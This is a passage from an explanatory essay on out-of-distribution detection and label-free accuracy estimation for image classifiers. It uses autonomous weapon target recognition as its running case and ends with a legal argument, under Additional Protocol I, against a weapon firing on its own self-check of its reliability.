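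The share of errors caught depends heavily on how many inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 vehicles and misclassifies 5% of familiar vehicles and every vehicle of a new type. If 100 vehicles are new types, the classifier makes 145 errors and a perfect OOD detector catches 100 of them, or 69%. If only 10 vehicles are new types, the detector catches 10 of about 60 errors, or 17%. In both cases, the classifier is wrong on 5% of the vehicles the detector accepts. No one can build a perfect OOD detector, but one would be very valuable because it would bring the weapon back to the error rate measured in testing, provided that the mix of familiar images had not also changed.

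Real detectors catch only some of the errors. One in the study, called Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any image whose features fall outside them. On average it caught 75% of errors, and 68% of its rejections were errors. Leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes raised the share of errors caught to 77%. Of the six detectors compared, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues recommend judging detectors by the errors they catch, which is easy with labelled data but covers only the shifts that somebody has labelled.

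### What detectors measure

Most detectors belong to one of three families. Confidence-based detectors use the classifier's outputs, and the simplest flags any input with low softmax confidence. Another uses the energy score,

$$\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)},$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the raw score for class $k$. It is 5.1 for the earlier raw scores of 5 and 3 but −94.9 for −95 and −97, which softmax can't tell apart.

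Distance-based detectors compare an image's features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis detector computes

$$\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c),$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within a class. A difference of 2 counts as 4 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but only as 0.25 along one with a standard deviation of 4. A simpler detector measures the distance to the nearest training images.

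The third family, density models, learns a probability density $p(x)$ for the training images and flags images where the density is low. These models don't need labels or a classifier.

Researchers usually report AUROC, on which guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Another common measure, FPR@95, has two meanings. In most of the studies below, including the earlier comparison by Rashid and colleagues, it is the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats unfamiliar images as the ones to detect, so its FPR@95 is the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. The figures below use the first meaning, which is closer to what matters for a weapon's gate.

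### From plants to look-alikes

Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD benchmark separates far-OOD images, which are relatively easy to detect, from near-OOD images, which resemble the known classes or have proved hard to detect. The difference in difficulty is large, and a recent study found an even larger one.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. The test's 655 photographs show things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that annotators had placed in one of them, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labelled as an electric ray. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on several networks. For each dataset, the table gives results for the detector with the lowest FPR@95 on EVA02-L, the network with the best classification accuracy.

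| Unfamiliar images | Share accepted (FPR@95) | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% | ViM |
| Textures | 21.2% | Mahalanobis++ |
| NINCO, checked by hand for known classes | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
| ImageNet-OOD, also checked by hand | 18.8% | NECO |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | ViM |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |

Unchecked datasets may contain some known classes, which makes detectors look worse than they are. The look-alikes in Fi-ImageNet-1k are an extreme case because they had already misled human annotators. The best AUROC on them was still 84.2%, which seems respectable, but the detector that achieved it accepts two out of three unfamiliar images.

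Choosing the best detector for each dataset also requires knowing the unfamiliar images beforehand. Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best in every setting. On ImageNet, ASH, which reshapes a network's features before scoring them, had the best results among methods that leave the trained classifier unchanged, with an AUROC of 78.2% on near-OOD images and 95.7% on far-OOD ones. On CIFAR-10, it reached 75.3% and 78.5%, compared with 88.0% and 90.7% for plain softmax confidence. Performance also depends on the network. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that ASH with a different network design had an average AUROC of 45.4% on ImageNet, which is worse than guessing.

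The energy score is equally unstable. It reached 89.5% on far-OOD images in OpenOOD, but 52.6% on one of the networks in *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026). GEN, another confidence-based score, reached 90.0% on that network, and adding a signal from the features raised this to 91.9%. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) finds that detectors also specialise outside the usual photograph collections, with some better on near-OOD images and others on far-OOD ones.

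Test scores can be misleading when developers try to fix this by training the detector on examples of unfamiliar images. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted detectors to network features using some images from an unfamiliar dataset and tested them on other images from the same dataset. They then repeated the test with detectors fitted only on other unfamiliar datasets. For a simple linear detector, average AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.7% on ImageNet and from 94.5% to 74.7% on CIFAR-100, where a score that used no unfamiliar images reached 80.8%. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not cause this problem. A weapon's developers could make the same mistake by training a detector on a collection of known decoys, and testing it on held-out photographs of those decoys would not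 reveal the mistake.

Guesses about unknown classes can also help models trained on images and captions, because these models match each image against a list of names that can include classes outside the known set. SigLIP2-g, the best such model in the Fi-ImageNet-1k study, accepted 71.8% of look-alikes. That share fell to 51.3% with a language model's list of similar but unknown classes, and to 6.0% when Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names. The model's features therefore contained most of the information needed to reject the look-alikes, but using it required someone to name the unknown objects.

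### Why a likely image can still be foreign

Density models seem better suited to the task because they learn what training images look like rather than how to separate classes. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, and then ran it on photographs of house numbers.

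Densities are given in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39, so Glow assigned much higher density to the unfamiliar images than to images of the kind it was trained on. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, which makes the average difference about 3,300 bits per image. Glow also assigned higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing images when it was trained on clothing. Two other kinds of density model produced the same errors. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

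Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the averages and variances of the two datasets. This can happen even if the density model is perfect. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while every unfamiliar input is exactly 0. The density is highest at 0, so the model assigns every unfamiliar input a higher density than almost any familiar one.

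Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain that the best way to rank inputs is by the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})},$$

and a density model supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar inputs follow the same bell curve and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of equal width centred on 2. The exact familiar density gives an AUROC of 86%. Simply treating larger numbers as less familiar gives 92%, the best possible. But if the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2, that rule would score 8%. Nobody can choose the right rule from the familiar data alone.

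### Uncertain, distant and unfamiliar

Li and colleagues make a similar objection to detectors that use a classifier. Low confidence means the classifier can't decide between known classes, and a large distance means an image has unusual features, but neither is the same as coming from a different distribution.

To show the problem with distance-based detection, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a Mahalanobis detector could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. Its AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because feature collapse had given cats and dogs similar features. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do. Even with the largest network tested, DINOv2 ViT-G, this classifier's AUROC on difficult ImageNet data was more than 5 points below perfect. Li and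 colleagues call this error irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might separate some images that a linear one can't.

Even with the right features, a detector can fail if it has no way to select the ones that matter. Restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the most useful directions varied between unfamiliar datasets, and directions that helped on one made detection worse on others.

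Confidence can also be low on familiar images, because some are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and confidence-based detectors separated these from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%. This is a valid criticism of OOD detection, but it matters less for a weapon. If an image shows a tank beside a truck and the classifier gives both similar scores, holding fire is sensible even though the image is familiar. High confidence on unfamiliar images is more dangerous. Across 14 networks, confidence-based detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images as familiar on average.

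Estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not solve this problem. They shrink as training data accumulate, but a model trained on more images of familiar vehicles can still encounter unfamiliar ones. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a Bayesian last layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew. Training a network to be uncertain about images from outside its known classes improved detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10 points. In a weapon, the same training might help it detect unfamiliar missile launchers but cause more mistakes on tanks in snow.

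### The case for using detectors

Better features have made some forms of detection much easier. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures Mahalanobis distance in the features of DINOv3, a family of large image networks trained without labels. Over nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, the average AUROC was between 98.4% and 99.4%, depending on network size. On the hardest pair, the largest network raised AUROC from 86.4% to 97.0%. An earlier method based on a generative model averaged 74.2%. These results show that detectors can be useful, but they don't extend to every unfamiliar object. In the Fi-ImageNet-1k study, a still larger DINOv3 network with its best detector accepted 64.4% of the look-alikes.

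Other researchers defend detection by redefining what it should find. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that most work targets new classes, but defines the task more broadly as finding inputs to which a model cannot, or should not, generalise. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also define the task around the deployed model, whatever the cause of the shift. Guérin and colleagues point out that engineers can use most existing OOD detectors as error detectors without modification. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns camera-based aircraft landing, takes the same position and calls unfamiliarity at best a rough proxy for error.

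Whether flagging an image counts as a mistake can depend on whether the goal is to detect unfamiliar classes or classification errors. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of known classes to the familiar images. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD ones, because the detector flagged many of the added photographs. They regard this as a fault, since a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog. But the classifier correctly labeled only 54% of the enlarged familiar set. When the detector flagged a blurry dog that the classifier had called a cat, the benchmark counted the flag as a mistake, even though a system that heeded it would have avoided acting on a wrong label.

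### Radar images of military vehicles

Unfamiliarity can also be a reason to examine an input more closely rather than withhold an answer. *GEPC* (2026) uses radar images of empty sea as the familiar data, so the detector flags ships. A target recogniser, by contrast, has to judge whether its answer about a vehicle is reliable.

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks to recognise ten types of military vehicle in simulated radar images taken from 13.5° to 16.5° above the horizontal. Networks trained without added noise correctly identified only 11–26% of real radar images taken from about 17°. Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised this to 73–92%. The researchers chose the noise level using those real images, so the improvement may be smaller on other real images.

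They then examined four of the networks in detail. A detector measured the distance from each image's features to the nearest training features and flagged the image if that distance exceeded a threshold. The threshold was meant to flag 1% of images like those in training. The ranges below cover the four networks.

| Images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6% | Accurate |
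| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | Accurate |
| Real, from 13.5° to 17.5° | 16–32% | Less accurate than on simulated images without noise |
| Real, from about 30° | 82–96% | Less accurate |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | No correct answer available |
| Random noise | 100% | No correct answer available |

The detector flagged noise-free simulated images more often than real images from similar angles, although the networks classified the simulated images more accurately. Using the share of flagged images to predict accuracy would therefore have ranked the two datasets in the wrong order. Rainey and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection cannot replace measuring performance.

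The images from 30° are closest to Simpson's test. The detector flagged most of them, and accuracy did fall. But the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate of the four at that angle, so the number of flagged images was a poor guide to accuracy.

A weapon that held fire on flagged images would still act on the rest. There were only 114 images from 30°, covering two vehicle types. The four networks left between 5 and 21 of them unflagged. Even if the network that left 21 had classified them all correctly, Geifman and El-Yaniv's counting bound would show only that its error rate on such images was below about 28%, using the earlier failure probability of one in a thousand.

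## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data in the field

Flagging unfamiliar images doesn't reveal the error rate on the rest. Engineers could measure that rate with labelled images from the new conditions, but labels from a battlefield are scarce and often arrive too late. Unlabelled images are much easier to get because every flight can record them. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled images, and in some cases to prove a bound on its error rate.

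### Two worlds with the same images

Suppose two worlds have the same training data, the same field images and the same classifier, which labels vehicles as tanks or trucks. In the first world, 95% of the classifier's field answers are right. In the second, every field image has the opposite true label, so only 5% are right. A self-check uses only the model, the training data and the field images, so it gives the same accuracy estimate in both worlds. An estimate of 95% would be 90 points too high in the second world. An estimate of 50% has the smallest worst-case error, but it is still off by 45 points in both. Collecting more images doesn't help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

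*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general condition for determining accuracy in the field without labels. Someone who knows the training distribution $p_s(x,y)$ and the distribution of field inputs $p_t(x)$ exactly can determine an arbitrary classifier's field accuracy if and only if their assumptions about the shift leave just one possible $p_t(y \mid x)$. If two remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other.

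The two worlds needn't be as extreme as opposite labels. Suppose that 90% of tanks and 30% of trucks have a long silhouette, and the classifier answers "tank" whenever it sees one. Half the training vehicles were tanks, so 60% of training images had long silhouettes. In the field, only 36% do. Either of two familiar kinds of shift could explain this:

| What changed | Answers right overall | "Tank" answers that are right |
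|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of silhouettes (covariate shift) | 83% | 75% |
| Only the share of tanks, now 10% (label shift) | 72% | 25% |

A method that is correct for covariate shift gives the wrong answer under label shift, and the images aren't enough to determine which shift has occurred. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) had already shown a similar result for learning in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They examined three assumptions: that the two input distributions are similar, that some available classifier does well on both, and that each input has the same label probabilities in both. If either of the first two is dropped, the remaining two don't guarantee successful learning. They also found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting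 the training examples greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other.

### What a fixed labelling rule rescues

The usual reply is that the world with opposite labels is absurd, since a photograph of a tank doesn't become a photograph of a truck when the weapon is deployed. This reply assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as a common assumption among methods that estimate performance without labels. The assumption rules out the opposite labels wherever training data exist. Engineers can then reweight their labelled images to match the field, as in the conformal repair for covariate shift, and calculate the accuracy.

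The assumption doesn't help where there are no training data. Suppose 70% of field images come from conditions that the training data cover, where the classifier is right 95% of the time, and 30% show an angle absent from training. The covered images contribute 66.5 points of accuracy and the others anything from 0 to 30, so total accuracy lies between 66.5% and 96.5%. The two-worlds argument still applies to the new angle, so any estimate can be wrong by at least 15 points. If every field image shows the new angle, accuracy could again be anything from 0 to 100%. The assumption also fails under concept shift, as with the captured tank.

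Even in covered regions, a camera almost never records exactly the same image twice. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about the two distributions. Engineers therefore also need an assumption about how labels carry over from one image to another, and the methods below differ mainly in that assumption.

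### Estimates from confidence scores

Garg and colleagues proposed a simple estimator called average thresholded confidence (ATC). Engineers choose a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled test images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those images. The share of field images above the same threshold is the estimate of field accuracy. For example, if the classifier is right on 90% of test images, engineers set the threshold so that 90% of those images lie above it. If 70% of field images lie above that threshold, the estimated field accuracy is 70%.

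ATC's estimates can be very accurate. With one network design, their average error was 0.8 percentage points on newly collected ImageNet photographs and 2.7 points on satellite images from other years and regions. ATC did worse when the field images showed new subtypes of known classes, which is what a new model of tank would be. Its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four such datasets, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 points when the subtypes were familiar.

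*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports a method whose estimates of a radar detector's error rate were mostly within 10 percentage points of the true rate. Estimates this accurate could reveal a collapse like the one in Simpson's test, but they could not show whether the error rate is below 2%.

Pouget and colleagues build a statistical test on estimates of this kind. Their suitability filter, described earlier, works with any classifier and passes a field batch only if estimated accuracy has probably fallen by no more than a margin $m$. If the estimates are too high on average by $\Delta_{\text{test}}$ on labelled test data and by $\Delta_{\text{field}}$ in the field, the correct margin is

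$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{test}} - \Delta_{\text{field}}.$$

If the test's statistical assumptions hold, this margin keeps the rate of wrong "suitable" outputs at or below a level engineers choose, such as 5%. Suppose $m$ is 3 points and the accuracy estimates are correct on test data but 10 points too high in the field. Then $m'$ is −7, so the field batch's estimated accuracy must be at least 7 points higher than the test data's to pass.

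The theorem doesn't specify a batch size. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the test set is large, about 1,400 field images give an 80% chance of passing a 2-point margin when accuracy hasn't changed. But $\Delta_{\text{field}}$ is unknown without labels, and Pouget and colleagues recommend regularly collecting a small labelled sample from the field. If accuracy is around 90%, measuring the correction to within 2 points would take roughly 900 labelled images. Those images would also give the accuracy directly, so the filter saves labels only if the same correction remains valid for later batches.

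Pouget and colleagues used no correction in their main experiments. At the 5% setting, the filter wrongly passed 1.8% of unsuitable batches of shifted satellite images and 3.1% of those of shifted cell images. They exclude label shift and deliberate manipulation, and say the method doesn't address safety-critical uses where performance on each input matters.

### Bounding error by looking for disagreement

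Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original classifier $h$ on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on field data. They use the critic's labels in place of the unknown true labels. If even the best critic can't disagree much with $h$ on the field data, $h$ probably has a low error rate there.

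Let $e_S$ and $e_T$ be the error rates of $h$ on familiar and field data, and let $d_S(c)$ and $d_T(c)$ be the rates at which it disagrees with a critic $c$. If $c$ disagrees with $h$ at least as much more in the field as the true labels do, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$e_T \le \hat e_S + \hat d_T(c) - \hat d_S(c) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},$$

where hats mark measured values, and $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of familiar and field images. A classifier with 5% error on familiar images, whose critic disagrees with it on 1% of those images and 26% of field images, has an error bound of 30% plus the square root. With $\delta = 0.01$ and unlimited familiar images, the square root is 18 points for 68 field images, the smallest batch in the study. It falls to 1 point at about 23,000.

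The critics in the study apply a linear rule either to the network's features or to its raw class scores. Rosenfeld and Garg compared the method with four estimators on 11 image datasets. The table includes two of the four:

| Method | Average size of the gap between predicted and true error | Shifts where true error was no higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
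| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic using class scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Critic using features | 28.1 points | 100% |

ATC's estimates were closer to the true error on average, but they were too low in 70% of cases, and the underestimation grew as the true error rose. The critic's bounds were looser but almost always valid.

Apart from sampling error, the assumption about the critic is equivalent to the bound itself, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental. The assumption predictably fails for some networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, which make familiar and field data look alike in feature space. A critic then has little difference between the two to use, even when $h$ is wrong. For networks trained this way, the bound from class scores was valid for only 75% of shifts.

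Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two classes, a critic trained with the original loss can fail to find the greatest disagreement even with unlimited data, which makes the bound too low. Critics trained with their replacement loss found at least as much disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. But when they set the allowed failure probability very low, the bounds from both losses failed more often than that probability.

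Rosenfeld and Garg defend their assumption partly on the grounds that nobody chooses the field data and true labels to defeat the classifier, but an enemy designing decoys would do so. Marchant and colleagues, whose work received Australian defence funding, tested field data altered to make the true error exceed the bound. Their loss function found more disagreement than the older ones, but they caution that the method's assumptions may not hold in practice. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor that uses disagreement to raise an alarm rather than to bound the error. Its guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift.

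### Abstaining on arbitrary field inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let a system decline to answer on some inputs. They make no assumption about the field inputs, which may even come from an adversary who knows the classifier. They do assume that one fixed rule $f$ labels both training and field inputs, and that it belongs to a known family with finite VC dimension $d$. Their algorithm works as follows:

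1. Train a classifier $h$ from the family on the labelled examples.
2. Search the family for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the field batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, then repeat until no such classifier exists.

The proof works because the true rule $f$ agrees with $h$ on the training data, which makes $f$ a candidate in step 2. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, the search would have found $f$ or another suitable classifier and continued. Each round rejects more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

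With $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabelled field examples, the share of future field inputs that the system both accepts and misclassifies is at most $2\epsilon^*$, and it rejects at most a share $\epsilon^*$ of training-like inputs, where

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For detectors that accept an interval of numbers, $d$ is 2. Keeping the error within 2%, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, then requires about 2.5 million training examples and as many field examples. For $d=10$, it requires about 14 million of each. Better algorithms might need fewer, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that against an adversary, both numbers must grow in proportion to $d/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case.

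The 2% is a share of all field inputs, including rejected ones. If the system accepts only 5% of them, as many as 40% of its accepted answers can be wrong. A weapon could then fire as many as 40% of its shots at wrong targets. The theorem also sets no fixed limit on how many field inputs the system rejects. Having no limit is unavoidable when the field looks nothing like the training data.

The search in step 2 can be computationally very hard. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give faster algorithms for several families when the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution. One such family contains rules that combine a fixed number of flat boundaries. They also allow for imperfect rules, with an error bound of

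$$\lambda_{\text{test}} + \frac{\lambda_{\text{train}} + e_{\min}}{\eta} + \epsilon.$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ are the training and field error rates of the rule in the family with the lowest total of the two, $e_{\min}$ is the lowest possible training error, and $\eta$ is the permitted rejection rate on training-like inputs. If all three error rates are 1% and $\eta$ is 10%, the bound is 21% plus $\epsilon$. A system cannot calculate $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ from unlabelled images because it depends on the field labels, so some assumption about the labels is unavoidable. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that if an adversary chooses the test inputs, learning is meaningless unless the training and test labels are related in some way.

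### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

The theory closest to self-certification comes from Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. Their learner receives labelled training examples and an unlabelled field batch. It either accepts the batch and outputs a classifier, or rejects the whole batch. With high probability, it must meet two requirements:

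- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error rate in the field is at most $\epsilon$.
- Completeness: if field inputs follow the same distribution as training inputs, it accepts.

Soundness must hold for every distribution of field inputs. In the basic version, one rule from a known family labels both the training and field data, and the training inputs follow a known distribution such as a bell curve.

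One of their methods is easiest to explain in two dimensions. Suppose a straight line through the origin separates tanks from trucks, and the training data fix its direction to within 1° either way. Labels are then uncertain only in two wedges, which together cover 4° of 360°, or 1.1% of training inputs if these are spread evenly in all directions. The learner counts the field inputs that fall in the wedges. If 1% do, the classifier's error on the batch is at most 1%, however unusual the other inputs are. If 30% do, the learner rejects the batch.

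The assumption that the boundary stays straight extends the labels into regions without training data. For a weapon trained on side views, developers would have to know that the same simple rule also separates tanks from trucks seen from above, and they can't confirm this from unlabelled overhead images.

For more complex rules, the learner checks whether moments, which are averages of products of input values, match between the training distribution and the field batch. This works if two simple polynomials, one always below the rule and one always above it, are close together on the training data. The average of a polynomial depends only on the moments, so if these match, the polynomials are also close together in the field. The number of moments grows quickly with the number of inputs. An image of 45 by 45 pixels has about 700 billion products of up to four pixel values.

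The table shows some of the families covered, where $d$ is the number of input values.

| Rule that assigns the labels | Distribution of training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| One flat boundary through the origin | Log-concave, which includes bell curves | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
| One flat boundary anywhere | Standard bell curve | $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |
| Region enclosed by $\ell$ flat boundaries | Standard bell curve or random bits | $d^{\tilde O(\ell^6/\epsilon^2)}$ |
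| Decision tree of size $s$ | Random bits | $d^{O(\log (s/\epsilon))}$ |

For the first family, the method that tolerates noisy labels uses $Cd^4/(\epsilon^2\delta)$ field examples, where $C$ is an unspecified constant. With ten input values ($d = 10$), a 2% target ($\epsilon = 0.02$) and a failure probability of one in a thousand ($\delta = 0.001$), it uses 25 billion times $C$ examples, although repeating the procedure can reduce the dependence on $\delta$. The wedge method, which requires noise-free labels, needs about 32,000 times its own constant. For some other families, including arbitrary convex regions, any such learner takes time exponential in $d$, even though ordinary learning is faster.

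*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict numbers, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. According to *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), the results in this field require structure in the training distribution but not in the test distribution. Photographs of vehicles don't follow a bell curve, and nobody knows whether a rule from one of these families labels them correctly.

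Completeness is also a weak guarantee, because a learner that rejects every shifted batch satisfies it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore study tolerant learners, which must also accept when the two input distributions are close in total variation distance.

### One batch and one engagement

A weapon about to fire needs a decision about one vehicle, which an algorithm that only accepts or rejects whole batches cannot give. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) appears to solve this problem by showing how to turn any such algorithm that works for every training distribution into one that accepts or rejects individual inputs. If the original algorithm rejects a batch of $m$ inputs, it has found a difference from the training data, so some test on a single input can detect that difference weakly, with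 an advantage of about $1/m$. Combining many such tests divides the inputs into regions, and the new algorithm rejects the regions where field inputs greatly outnumber training inputs.

The conversion implies that, without assumptions about the training distribution, certifying even a single flat boundary is at least as hard computationally as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the field data. Weapon developers could do something similar by asking analysts to label selected images before deployment.

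But the new algorithm still needs a sample of field inputs to find the regions, and its guarantee is only an average over the field distribution. A weapon entering new conditions starts without that sample. With a single field image, the square-root term in Rosenfeld and Garg's bound is 152 percentage points, so the bound is uninformative. Recording video doesn't help, because the theorems require independent examples and a thousand frames of one vehicle are nearly identical. If a weapon has recorded 20 vehicles, treating each as one example leaves an uncertainty of 34 percentage points.

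Several weapons or reconnaissance drones could pool their images to build a large enough batch. Suppose this produces a valid upper bound of 5% on the classifier's error rate in one sector of the front, where 2% of the vehicles are civilian buses. The classifier could label every bus a tank and still stay within the bound. The bound also applies only to the conditions in which the images were collected, so it may no longer hold if the weather changes or the enemy repaints its trucks before the weapon fires.

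Goldwasser and colleagues show that examining inputs one at a time can also miss an attack that a batch would reveal. An adversary who finds one image that the classifier gets wrong can repeat it many times. Each copy may look ordinary on its own, so a rule that checks each input separately can accept them all. An algorithm that examines the whole batch can reject the suspicious cluster, but a weapon can't use this method on the first such decoy it encounters because the cluster has not yet formed.

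## The argument against firing on a weapon's own judgment of its reliability

The results described so far concern what a self-check can establish. Whether a weapon may fire on the strength of a self-check is also a question of law and ethics. The argument against it has four premises:

1. A weapon may fire without a fresh human decision about the target only if there is good reason to believe that its error rate in present conditions is below an acceptable limit.
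2. When the weapon is about to fire, its self-check has only the trained model, the training data and the input from the weapon's sensors.
3. This material yields a limit on the error rate only if the shift since training is of a restricted kind.
4. The same material cannot establish that the shift is of that kind.

If the premises are true, the weapon's own report of its reliability doesn't entitle a commander to rely on the weapon, and a good reason to do so has to come from somewhere else. It doesn't follow that nobody may use the weapon, or that it is inaccurate. A recogniser can be right 99% of the time in fog without anyone knowing it.

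### Why the weapon cannot check the restriction itself

The premise about what information the weapon has available is nearly true by definition. More sensors would give the weapon more input, but still no correct labels. A radio message that the enemy has captured some tanks would help, but that evidence comes from outside the weapon.

Every method so far has needed the shift to be restricted. For example, conformal prediction needs exchangeable data or known new frequencies, and Garg and colleagues proved that no method of estimating accuracy without labels works for every kind of shift.

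A short calculation supports the last premise. Suppose that the weapon certifies itself whenever some computation on its material gives a favourable result, and that engineers allow a share $\delta$ of false certificates. The error rate is acceptable in world A but not in world B. If $d$ is the total variation distance between what the weapon observes in the two worlds, then

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(\text{certify}) \le \Pr\nolimits_B(\text{certify}) + d \le \delta + d.$$

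If the observations have the same distribution in both worlds, $d$ is zero. With $\delta$ at 0.1%, the weapon can certify itself in world A at most 0.1% of the time, even though it would always be right to do so. If $d$ is 0.3, the limit rises to 30.1%.

Captured tanks provide such a pair of worlds, since the images are the same whoever is inside. Engineers can avoid the limit by ruling out world B in advance, for instance with intelligence reports showing that the enemy has captured no tanks. The certificate's justification then comes from the reports.

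### Doubt and precaution in the law of armed conflict

The premise that firing requires good reason to believe the error rate is low is normative. Its main legal support is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 50(1) states that in case of doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) requires attackers who doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is contributing to military action to presume that it isn't. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective.

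Article 57 is the most relevant to a target recogniser. Article 52(3) concerns how people are using an object, while a recogniser typically misidentifies the object itself. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) argues that the duty to verify applies to the specific object under attack. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but that doesn't show the object on the sensor is a launcher rather than a lorry. If the weapon selects its own target, its operators cannot complete the verification when they activate it, because they don't yet know which object it will select.

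According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a different view, suggesting in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that operators must verify targets in full before launch. Either reading supports the premise. If operators must verify everything before launch, they need to know how often the weapon will be wrong in the conditions it will meet. If part of the duty continues after launch, the weapon's own processing must do some of it. Sari lists four elements of verification: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status and singling out the individual target. A self-check is an attempt to automate the second of these.

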